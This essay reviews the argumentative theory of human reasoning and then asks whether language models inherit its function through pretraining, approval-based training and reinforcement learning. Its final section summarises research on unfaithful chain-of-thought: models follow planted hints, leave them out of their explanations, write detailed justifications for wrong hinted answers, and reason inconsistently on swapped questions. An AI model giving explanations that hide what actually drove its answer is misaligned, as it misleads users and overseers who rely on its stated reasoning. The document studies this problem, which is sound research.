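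Some psychologists blame the bias on limited working memory. They argue that people can hold only a little information in mind at once, so looking for counterexamples is too hard. A version of the card task counts against this explanation. Erica Dawson and colleagues replaced the rule about vowels with stereotypes about groups of people. When the stereotype was unflattering to the participants' own group, more than half of them found the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. The task was no easier for these participants, but they wanted the rule to be false.

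The psychologist Christopher Wolfe, commenting on the 2011 article, objected that the bias is not tied to people's opinions. He and Anne Britt had assigned people to write essays for or against an unpopular proposal and given them texts on both sides. The writers left out the opposing case as often when they argued against their own view as when they argued for it. Mercier and Sperber replied that these writers were given arguments, so they did not have to do the hard part, which is inventing reasons against themselves. They also doubted that essays reveal much about a basic ability, just as novels don't reveal who can speak.

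Wolfe also found that readers rate an essay as better, and agree with it more, when it brings up the other side and rebuts it. This is harder for the theory to explain, because if the bias evolved to help people persuade, it should not make them less persuasive. Mercier answers that a speaker in conversation can wait for the listener's objection, while an essay writer cannot. This is plausible, but it assumes that our ancestors argued mostly face to face with people who answered back.

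Other scholars, including the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who wrote *The enduring enigma of reason*, doubt that the bias is an adaptation for arguing at all. The philosopher Uwe Peters proposed a different function in a 2022 article, *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* He argues that when people hold on to their beliefs about others, they influence those people until the beliefs come true. For example, a teacher convinced that a pupil is gifted may notice every sign of it, give the pupil harder work, and end up with a gifted pupil. This could well be one benefit of the bias. But it fits beliefs about people better than beliefs about cards, and it doesn't obviously explain why people become better critics when an argument seems to come from a stranger.

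### Are listeners fair?

For the theory to hold, listeners must be able to tell good arguments from bad, including arguments against their own views. In a 1979 study, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for introducing a compulsory final exam. Some read strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam, and others read weak ones, such as the claim that undergraduates should take exams because graduate students have to. Students whom the exam would affect responded much more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones.

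In the same year, Charles Lord and colleagues published an experiment that seems to show the opposite. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods and opposite results. Each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much worse. Later experiments found that people spend longer on arguments whose conclusions they dislike, and spend most of that time looking for flaws.

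Mercier and Sperber say that these participants had stopped evaluating arguments and started producing them, using the task to build a case for an opinion they already held. Mercier gives a similar explanation for "backfire" effects, in which people who read a message against their view come to hold that view more strongly. He suggests that they judge the message fairly, then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer. This may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test. If researchers count every unfair evaluation as production, no experiment could show that listeners are biased.

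Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is a kind of intuition, but ask how rationality within one person relates to rationality between people. They suggest that logic, probability theory and game theory may clarify this. Probability theory at least gives a measure of an argument's strength, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. A listener should multiply the odds they gave the conclusion before hearing the argument by this ratio.

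A hunter points to dry droppings to show that the herd has left. If dry droppings are nine times as likely when the herd has gone as when it is still there, a companion who thought the odds were 4 to 1 against its having gone should now put them at 9 to 4 in favour, a probability of about 69%. A companion who started at 19 to 1 against should move to 19 to 9 against, or about 32%. The second companion has judged the argument correctly and still rejects its conclusion. Experiments that measure only whether people change their minds can't distinguish this companion from a stubborn one. Mercier makes the same point without the arithmetic, and cites studies in which people's judgments of everyday arguments follow this kind of calculation reasonably well.

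Mercier and Sperber accept the probabilistic approach as complementary to their own theory. It specifies how people should change their beliefs in response to arguments, while their theory is meant to explain why people have the ability to do so. Their theory depends on the probabilistic approach more than they admit, because the claim that listeners judge arguments well means little without a standard of good judgment.

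Mercier and Sperber (2019) make another prediction that is easier to test. They expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand the speaker's reasons, but not how good people find those reasons once they have put in a given amount of effort. A proof, for example, convinces competent mathematicians regardless of its author's character. Mercier and two colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. Still, Mercier's 2016 review lists as an open question whether people's prior beliefs or their trust in the source bias their first reading of an argument.

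Another objection is that people argue badly without training. The philosopher Maralee Harrell says that untrained students can usually find the conclusion of a simple argument but struggle to identify the premises and how they support it. Mercier and Sperber reply that people can argue well without being able to diagram an argument, just as they can speak fluently without being able to say what a verb is.

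### Choosing what is easy to defend

The best-known experiment on choices people make because they can justify them is Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir's 1992 study. Participants imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. Most people accepted the second round if they were told they had won the first, and most also accepted if they were told they had lost, but most refused if they didn't know the result.

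This is odd, because the unknown result could only be a win or a loss, and they would have played either way. Tversky and Shafir explain it by the reasons people give themselves. A winner can afford to risk half the winnings, and a loser has a chance to make up the loss. Someone who doesn't know the result can't use either reason, and so has no reason to play. When the researchers changed the gamble so that the same reason applied after a win and after a loss, the difference disappeared.

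The effect may be fragile. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with several hundred people online. They did not find the effect in the gamble but did find it in a companion problem about paying to put off a decision.

Itamar Simonson's 1989 experiments on the attraction effect test the role of justification more directly. He offered people a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, priced so that many people chose each. He then added a third beer that was no better than the good one but cost more. This gave people a reason to choose the good one, and more of them did. The shift grew when people had to justify their choice to others. People who chose this way also departed further from the preferences they had stated beforehand. In other experiments, people who knew the products well were less susceptible, which fits the idea that reasons determine choices when intuitions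 are weak.

Evidence from animals is harder to reconcile with the theory. Mercier and Sperber proposed that other species should not make mistakes that come from seeking reasons. In 2011 they cited a review by Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton, who found that animals and young children do not seem to persist with something because of what they have already put into it, as human adults do. But in 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues found that mice and rats also become less willing to give up on a reward the longer they have waited for it. In 2002 Sharoni Shafir and colleagues had already reported that adding a poor option changes which of two better ones honeybees and gray jays choose. People may well reach the same choices in a different way, but bees don't justify their choices to anyone, so the attraction effect is not by itself a sign of reasoning.

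Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran also question whether such choices are mistakes. In another experiment, most people picked a large cockroach-shaped chocolate over a small heart-shaped one, because it was hard to justify taking less chocolate. Mercier and Sperber call this the wrong choice, given what psychologists know about disgust. But an ancestor who regularly chose the bigger portion would have eaten better. If reasons often lead people to the more useful option, an intellectualist can explain reason-based choice as a generally sound habit that fails in a few unusual cases.

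### What the older theories were about

In *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, Mascarenhas (2019) accepts Mercier and Sperber's account of how people handle reasons but criticizes their attack on the older theories, using particular cases. He calls quick inferences about the world "first-order" to distinguish them from inferences about reasons.

Mascarenhas's clearest example is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman with a history of political activism and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. About 85% of people chose the second, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people automatically replace the question about probability with an easier one about how typical she seems, without first looking for a reason.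 A theory about persuading others adds nothing to this explanation, and Mascarenhas sees no reason to think that such intuitions serve any purpose other than making good enough decisions.

He applies the same test to the puzzle about the ball that seems to cost 10 cents. Friends who discuss the puzzle are more likely to solve it, but he suspects that the discussion doesn't change their quick feeling that the answer is 10 cents.

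The card task is mixed evidence for the theory. If researchers add "not" to the rule, so that a vowel goes with a number that is *not* even, people still choose E and 4, which are now the right cards. The words in the rule seem to draw people's attention to the cards it mentions. Mercier and Sperber agree, and say that people then use reasoning to justify the cards they have already noticed. So the 10% success rate reflects both a misleading intuition and a failure to correct it. Only the failure to correct it is evidence about what reasoning is for, and the theory doesn't explain the intuition. Mascarenhas, however, feels no immediate pull towards any card, and suspects that his errors arise when he deliberates.

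### Modules and borrowed tools

Several reviewers accept the social account of reasoning but question the claim that reason is a module. Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary case persuasive, apart from minor complaints, but doubts that reason is a module. Chater and Oaksford ask in what sense, if any, it could be one. Mascarenhas takes Mercier and Sperber to mean little more by "module" than a function of the mind, and if so, few people would disagree. A stronger claim, that reasoning is a separate mechanism with its own evolutionary history, would need a different kind of evidence from the experiments above.

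Other critics accept that reasoning began as a social tool but suggest that it later gained other functions, a process biologists call exaptation. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, concedes that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but holds that people then came to use it for reflective thought and serious decisions. Keith Frankish made a similar proposal, and suggested that people also use reasons to strengthen their resolve. Sterelny likewise allows that reasoning may have gained a private function after its public use was established.

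Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out, but they reply that the apparent failings of reasoning, many of which Evans himself discovered, make better sense if arguing is still its main function. They also say that natural selection could have strengthened resolve directly rather than through arguments. Their reply to Evans counts against a long period of genetic adaptation to solitary thought, which should have removed some of the one-sidedness. It counts less against the possibility that people learn to use an ability that evolved for arguing when they think alone. In studies that Mercier cites, students who had argued a great deal with others went on to write more balanced essays by themselves, with more counterarguments and better evidence. People reasoning alone can apparently learn to supply the opposing arguments, though Mercier and Sperber also note that direct teaching of critical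 thinking has had disappointing results.

### Can anyone test what reasoning evolved for?

Even if people reason best when they argue, it would not follow that reasoning evolved for arguing. Literate adults recognise printed words faster than almost any other kind of complex pattern, but writing is only a few thousand years old and most people's ancestors could not read until recently, so the skill comes from practice. People also get far more practice at arguing with family and friends than at testing rules about cards, which might explain much of the difference in how well they do at each.

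The most useful evidence here comes from age and culture. Children argue from about the age of two. In one experiment, three-year-olds had to decide which way a dog had gone. They tended to believe a character who had seen it go that way over one who gave a circular reason, that it went that way because it went in that direction. Three-year-olds have had little schooling in argument, though they have heard plenty of it. In another study, children up to eight still had trouble telling strong from weak arguments for an unequal division of goods. Mercier and Sperber say that no one has described a culture without reasoning and argument, and that the gains from discussion among Maya adults make it unlikely that reasoning is a purely Western invention. But a skill can be universal because every society needs it and passes it on. Mercier and Sperber also acknowledge that arguments leave no fossils,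 so there is no fossil evidence to consult.

Stronger evidence would be a feature that makes sense for only one function, as the flat human foot suits walking better than running. For Mercier and Sperber, that feature is that people argue one-sidedly for their own views but judge others' arguments fairly. A general reluctance to change one's mind would explain the one-sided arguing, and any mind that cares about truth would judge others' arguments fairly. The combination is harder to explain if reasoning is for solitary thought, so the Trouche experiment matters more than the larger and more famous effect with the cards. The experiment needs repeating with the better reasoners included and with arguments about subjects that people care about.

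Even if the evidence matched the theory perfectly, it would not settle Heyes's question of whether genes or upbringing fitted reasoning to argument. Dutilh Novaes offers upbringing as an alternative, in which social and cultural surroundings shape how people produce and judge arguments. The theory was still under debate in 2023, when Ladislav Koreň published *Have Mercier and Sperber untied the knot of human reasoning?* To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare children who grow up around very different amounts of argument and find out whether they become one-sided speakers and fair listeners at the same age.

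## Can a language model inherit what reasoning is for in humans?

If upbringing can adapt people's reasoning to argument, as Heyes and Dutilh Novaes suggest, then the function of reasoning can pass between generations without genes. Something similar might happen with language models, which had no ancestors who needed to persuade doubtful companions but are trained on an enormous number of people's spoken and written attempts to persuade each other.

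"Inherit" could mean three things. A model could pick up the wording of justification, such as "because" and "it follows that". It could pick up habits, such as giving reasons for only one side or stopping at the first adequate reason. Or it could acquire the function of reasoning, giving reasons because they convince people.

A person can have one of these without the others. An actor who plays a barrister has the wording, but his speeches don't decide whether anyone goes to prison. A retired barrister who still argues over household chores as if he were in court has kept the habit after the job has ended.

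We can find inherited wording by reading a model's output, and inherited habits by running experiments. To identify a function, we need to know a trait's history, because function concerns why the trait persisted. Mercier and Sperber had to work backwards from the features of human reasoning, much as a biologist infers from flat feet that humans evolved to walk. This method is unreliable for anything that learns by copying. A statue has flat feet too, because the sculptor copied a person who walked. A model might likewise give one-sided reasons only because the people who wrote its training text did. But a model's history is far better documented than our ancestors' history, at least when its developers publish the details, so we can look directly at what kept a trait in place.

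### Text written for readers

Most written reasoning is meant for a reader, and its writers often reached their conclusions before they started writing. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (2012) notes that people often work backwards from the goal to find a proof, then rewrite it forwards because readers find that easier to follow.

Suppose a student wants to show that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive x. The student starts with the goal, multiplies by x to get x² + 1 ≥ 2x, moves everything to one side, and notices that x² − 2x + 1 is (x − 1)², which can't be negative. The finished proof reverses these steps, going from (x − 1)² ≥ 0 to x + 1/x ≥ 2. Readers can check every line but can't tell why anyone would start there, and a model trained on such proofs learns to start there too.

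The same is true outside mathematics. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) points out that internet text doesn't normally include the thinking behind it, though some does, such as forum threads in which people change their minds. But if Mercier and Sperber are right that people mostly find their reasons after their conclusions, a model's training text contains many more justifications than records of how people reached their conclusions.

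*Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024) cites Mercier and Sperber and hypothesizes that language models are capable of fast argumentative thinking because they are trained on human communication. It predicts that prompting a model to argue will improve its reasoning. These claims are about ability, and a model could argue well whatever purpose its arguments serve.

### What a copied word is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function could explain how copying text also copies its function. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2014) says that, in the simplest cases, an item's proper function is what earlier items of its kind did that helps explain why people or organisms kept copying them. This extends selected function to things that spread by learning. Statements, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. Speakers would stop making statements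 if nobody ever believed them, and hearers would stop believing them if they never benefited. Millikan calls this a stabilizing function because it keeps speakers making statements and hearers believing them. Mercier and Sperber say much the same about communication in general.

The account suggests that the word "because" survives since it sometimes gets hearers to accept one claim on the strength of another, and hearers sometimes benefit. The speaker doesn't have to intend this. When a small child says "More juice!", one function of the words may be to make an adult believe that the child wants juice, even if the child has no concept of belief. Words also don't have to succeed every time. Children keep pestering their parents because it works often enough, even though it usually fails. So "because" could keep its ordinary function in a model's output even if the model intends nothing and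 many readers aren't persuaded.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's theory to language models to ask whether their words mean anything. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence, the ant has not used the sentence, because the sentence's history has nothing to do with the trail. Grindrod argues that a model is different because its training text is a record of people using words for purposes, and to predict that text well the model has to pick up on the factors that led people to choose one word over another. The purposes of words therefore help to explain why the model produces them, which would not be true of a very simple program that looks only at the previous word. Grindrod accepts that models, unlike humans, come to produce words through a massive analysis of past usage.

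If this is right, when a model writes "the ball costs 5 cents because...", the function of that sentence is to convince a reader, and the model wrote it partly because such sentences have convinced readers before. This is the best argument that models inherit what reasoning is for in humans, and it does not require the model to have a mind.

However, the argument is about expressions, and Mercier and Sperber's theory is about a mental ability. The hunter who pointed at dry droppings gave a reason without using the word "because". Even if the model's words have kept their function, we still need to know what the process that combines them is for. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, notes that people usually reproduce words and grammatical patterns, which they combine in new ways, rather than whole sentences. A model may also copy larger patterns, such as the outline of a proof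 by contradiction. But the rationale it writes for a particular answer is usually new, so the rationale's purpose has to come partly from whatever produced it.

In Millikan's theory, the function of words can differ from the purpose of the speaker who uses them. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, imagines someone who says "Open the door" only to set off a booby trap. The words still have the function of getting the hearer to open the door. Similarly, a system with some other function could produce a rationale in words whose function is to convince readers. Millikan also warns that people copy some patterns blindly, not because of anything the patterns do, so copying alone doesn't prove that a function has been passed on.

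*Millikan, meaning and minimalism* raises a more basic objection, a suspicion that the idea of what something "is selected for" doesn't carry over properly from biology to language. If so, the argument for inheritance fails at its first step. The argument against inheritance would also need restating, because it too relies on selection outside biology.

### What each stage of training rewards

The process that produces a model's reasons depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a kind of artificial selection. On their view, the function of a set of weights is the part it played in reducing the loss, a measure of the model's error. Natural selection acts on random variation, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this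 difference matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal.

Standard accounts of function are hard to apply to language models because they require a trait to be reproduced, and training changes a single set of weights instead of reproducing it. Philosophers face the same problem with traits that first arise during an animal's life. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses two solutions. Justin Garson's theory drops the requirement of reproduction. Millikan's theory lets a new item take its function from the device that made it. For example, a bee's dance has the function of sending other bees in a particular direction even if no bee has danced it before. Both solutions seem to allow the dispositions that training preserves to have functions. If so, we can look for the function of a model's reasons by asking what training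 rewarded them for.

In pretraining, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. If a web page says that the ball costs 10 cents "because 1.10 minus 1.00 is 0.10", giving this bad reason a higher probability lowers the model's loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the general point that pretraining does not select against false or incoherent output. It selects only for probable continuations, which often happen to be sensible too.

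Nobody reads the model's reasons during pretraining, so they persuade nobody. Training preserves the ability to predict how people justify themselves, but a model can do this without justifying itself or sharing the purpose people have when they give reasons.

A model can still pick up writers' habits at this stage. To predict texts that give one-sided reasons, it has to continue them one-sidedly. But the training text includes writers on both sides of most disputes, so the model learns to continue whichever case it is given. This isn't quite myside bias, because the model need not have a side of its own.

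Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on texts that developers have chosen. A pattern of reasoning persists at this stage because it appears in those texts. Millikan holds that artifacts have the functions their makers intended, so the pattern's function depends on why the developers included it. They might include worked solutions because these improve accuracy, because users like to see the working, or both.

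Training on human approval is the stage that most resembles the process the argumentative theory describes. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge that draws on Mercier and Sperber, calls this kind of selection approval-shaped. The model develops a sense of what a reader will accept, and the audience does any checking afterwards. Reasons that satisfy readers become more likely, which is roughly how Mercier and Sperber think human speakers became good at producing such reasons.

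In Mercier and Sperber's theory, listeners can be harmed by accepting a bad argument, but people paid by the hour to compare two answers about tax law rarely suffer if they prefer the one that sounds better and is wrong. The model also gains nothing from one conclusion over another, as long as the rater likes the answer. Training on raters' approval may therefore be closer to the function that Mercier and Sperber added in 2017, which is to make the speaker look like a reliable partner, since the rater is in effect choosing between two candidates, partly by how well their answers are explained. Human listeners can also become warier after being fooled, whereas a reward model, the network that learns to predict the raters' judgments, stays as easy to fool until the developers train it again.

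Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, resembles the intellectualist function instead. Zelikman and colleagues give a simple mathematical version in which the written reasoning is an intermediate step, so the probability of answer y to question x is the sum of p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) over every possible rationale r. When the answer is right, training makes the rationale and answer more probable together. Wrong attempts have no effect. The formula has no term for a reader or for the quality of the reasons, and rationales persist because they tend to come before right answers.

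Because the steps are not scored, bad ones can be rewarded. A model guessing at random on a five-choice test would be right one time in five, and its reasons for those correct guesses would count as successes. A right-or-wrong test also gives a search very little guidance. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for formal proofs, gets around this. Rater models compare incomplete proofs in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and their judgments guide the search. Those are standards an audience would use, so the search again relies on something like approval, although a proof checker decides whether the finished proof is valid.

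A model that has been through all these stages gives reasons for several purposes at once. It inherits its wording from people and can pick up their habits, but the function of its reasoning comes mainly from its own training. Where that function is to convince readers, the model probably didn't inherit it, because raters who like convincing reasons would select for them whatever the purpose of the earlier text, just as flight evolved separately in birds and bats. Where the function is to reach correct answers, the closest human parallel is Evans's suggestion that people took an ability that evolved for arguing and used it in private thought, though in a model this change takes only days or weeks.

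### Reasons written backwards from the answer

Developers who want written reasoning to train on have plenty of questions with known answers, but few records of how anyone reached those answers. They often show a model the question and answer and have it write the missing steps.

The rationalization step in STaR (the "Self-Taught Reasoner" of Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) is an early example, though the model saw the right answer only for questions it had first got wrong on its own. Each round of training started again from the original model and used rationales the improved model had written.

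Training on rationalizations, which are reasons written backward from a known answer, helped the model learn. In adding numbers of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working. Accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization. Addition is a favourable case, however, because there is a standard way to carry digits, so the working looks the same whether or not the writer knows the total. In most subjects, a writer who knows the answer has more freedom to go straight to it.

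More recently, researchers have asked models to invent a whole train of thought. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) gave a model a finished technical text and told it to write the thoughts of an expert preparing to write that text. The model had to consider two or three approaches and then choose the one that best fitted the text, so the outcome was settled before the deliberation began. The instructions suggested phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?" *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) had a model reconstruct the "inner monologues" that would lead to a known answer, including self-checks, and used the results in the later part of base training.

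Developers can also tell a model to express doubt without giving it the answer. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), the model had to solve the problems itself, but the researchers told it to include self-doubt and gave it lines to use, such as "Wait, does this actually work?" They wanted the model to reconsider when it noticed a mistake, and some of its doubts may well have been useful. Still, a model that learns from such texts learns what doubt looks like from another model that was told to express it.

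Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied what goes wrong when a model writes reasoning towards a known answer. The teacher model is given both the question and the answer, but the student model that trains on its reasoning will later have to reason from the question alone. Peng and colleagues expect the student to pick up a linear, confident style with little exploration, which suits a writer who already knows the answer.

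They measured in three ways how much a piece of reasoning depends on the answer:

- Lexical anchoring is the overlap between the words of the reasoning and the words of the answer. It leaves out words that were already in the question and gives more weight to rare ones.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much the sight of the answer narrows the choice of each next word, on average. If four words were equally likely without the answer (2 bits of uncertainty) and two are equally likely with it (1 bit), that word contributes 1 bit.
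- Probabilistic anchoring is how far the reasoning gives the answer away. If each token of the answer carries 2 bits of surprise for someone who has seen only the question, and 0.5 bits for someone who has also read the reasoning, the score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Some of the last kind is unavoidable, since good reasoning should make its conclusion less surprising. Peng and colleagues therefore compared the scores with those of reasoning the model wrote without seeing any answer. They used 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots on the site LMArena, paired with strong responses from a larger model.

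Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring, so the answer had more influence on each step while leaving fewer visible signs. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychological theory that people who try not to think of something have to keep monitoring for it. That is only an analogy, because their measure shows that the answer narrowed the choice of words but not why. Still, the result means that readers can't judge whether reasoning is a rationalization by looking for the answer in it.

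Their own method first has the model write a skeleton, a list of steps labeled "plan", "infer", "backtrack" and so on, with no specific values. The model then writes the full reasoning to fit. This lowered all three scores. When they also trained a teacher model for this task, its students scored up to 10 points higher than students whose teachers had tried to hide the answer. But the teacher still sees the answer at both steps, so when the skeleton includes backtracking, the teacher has planned the mistake with the correct answer available.

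The accuracy gain matters for inheritance because students did better or worse depending on how their teachers had written the reasoning. The purpose behind a rationale can therefore shape the text in ways that affect whoever learns from it. The student picked up habits from the text but still had its own function, which in this case was to produce answers without seeing them first.

### The history of one word

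"Wait" has become the best-known sign that a model is reasoning. In conversation, people say it to stop somebody else, but reasoning models write it to themselves before they recheck a step. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the word became several times more frequent as their model R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning, and they described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its work. If reinforcement learning produces the word, then models would seem to write "wait" because it leads to right answers, and the habit need not be inherited from humans.

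In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They gave the models 500 competition-style mathematics problems and counted how often the word appeared. In 18 cases, outcome-based reinforcement learning had started directly from a pretrained model that almost never used "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Similar phrases, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take the word's place.

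By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using the word "wait" when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models. The exception began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps", presumably because its teacher did. In the Olmo 3 family, "wait" was almost absent after pretraining and jumped to about 4 per 1,000 tokens in the later part of base training, when the developers added worked "thinking" text. The one reinforcement-learning run that acquired the word started from Qwen3-4B. Kou and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data already included such text, but they can't confirm this.

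Reinforcement learning had very different effects on models that already used the word "wait". In Olmo 3, one version of the training raised the word's frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own version, which did not penalise drifting away from that model, and the frequency did not rise. They also taught a small model to say "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 solutions, then rewarded it for correct answers. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control run with a much higher length limit gave almost the same result, so the word did not disappear just because training favoured shorter answers.

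These results are good evidence that models mostly get the word "wait" from text, and that rewarding correct answers rarely produces it and doesn't always preserve it. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. Outside their own experiments, the models they compared also differed in other ways. The reinforcement-learning runs used only fairly small models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only mathematics in English. They also counted a word rather than acts of reconsidering, and a model can recheck a step without using the word.

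Conclusions about function are harder to draw. If "wait" survived because it helped models reach right answers, we would expect most training that rewards right answers to preserve it. The small model that lost it still improved, so the word is at least not necessary. But its increase in Olmo 3 doesn't show that it helped there, because training raises the probability of everything in a successful attempt, including words that made no difference, much as a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

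In another experiment, which bears more directly on the word's function, Kou and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 model partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error they had inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the solutions with errors and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a better sign of an error, although it also appeared more often when nothing was wrong. So in this model "wait" is more than decoration, but the model may detect the error internally and "wait" may merely accompany the discovery, as a gasp does in a person.

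None of this tests whether the function of a model's reasons is to persuade, because in these runs the reward depended on the answer and no reader judged the steps. Even testing whether "wait" helps would require an experiment that removes the word or the rechecking it introduces. Researchers have already suppressed such words in finished models, and Kou and colleagues cite work in which this only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. But a model that can't write "wait" may write "but" instead, so a better test would block the rechecking itself, whatever words the model uses.

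## Do models settle on an answer and then write reasons for it?

Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to make a model's written steps match the way it reached its answer. The steps may only support a conclusion the model had already reached, as Mercier and Sperber think people's reasons mostly do. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls such reasoning "post-hoc".

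To detect whether a model settled on an answer before writing its reasons, researchers need to know what caused the answer without relying on those reasons. The simplest way is to introduce the cause themselves.

### Hints that models leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a few solved multiple-choice questions as examples, with the right answer always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the position of the answers. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed reasons for choosing it.

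Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in a similar way in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains that left it out tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

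A changed answer is imperfect evidence of influence, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this objection to existing tests of faithfulness in general, and also doubts that models' self-explanations are faithful.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Six kinds of hint, tested across 498 questions, changed 10,276 answers. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model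 may have changed. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, and are more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often models in general hide their reasons.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that they had picked the option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. This is hard to explain if models simply leave out bad justifications, because a stolen answer key is a very bad one. Developers may have trained models to remark on anything that looks like cheating, but Young's experiment doesn't test this.

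Young also measured the rate for the professor's opinion with a second method, which counted any chain containing phrases such as "professor believes" and passed only the remaining chains to a panel of judges. This method gave 97.3%. The lower figure comes from a judge model that had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of their own working. Solver C did much the same with the friend's answer.

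Reasoning models also write two texts, a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. In a rough count of keywords, Young found that the thinking mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases. The hint appeared in the thinking but not the answer in 55.4% of them, and in the answer but not the thinking in 0.5%. Young calls this suppression, but a shorter text has to leave most things out, and a keyword count can't show whether the models dropped the hint more often than other equally important points. Either way, a user who reads only the answer gets reasons for the conclusion but usually doesn't learn about the hint that led to it.

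Closed commercial models show the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed a wrong hint on medical questions 80%, 74% and 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

None of these experiments shows how a model gets from the hint to its reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and one of its steps gave the value 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal signals that produced that step and found that the model had worked backwards, writing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. This is the clearest case of a conclusion coming first, but the prompt supplied it.

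### The same question asked backwards

Few users plant hints in their questions, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for post-hoc reasoning without them. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions that compare two things, then asked each one again with the two swapped. Exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes".

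One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes for the same reason. Instead, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that applied either consistently would have used it for both questions.

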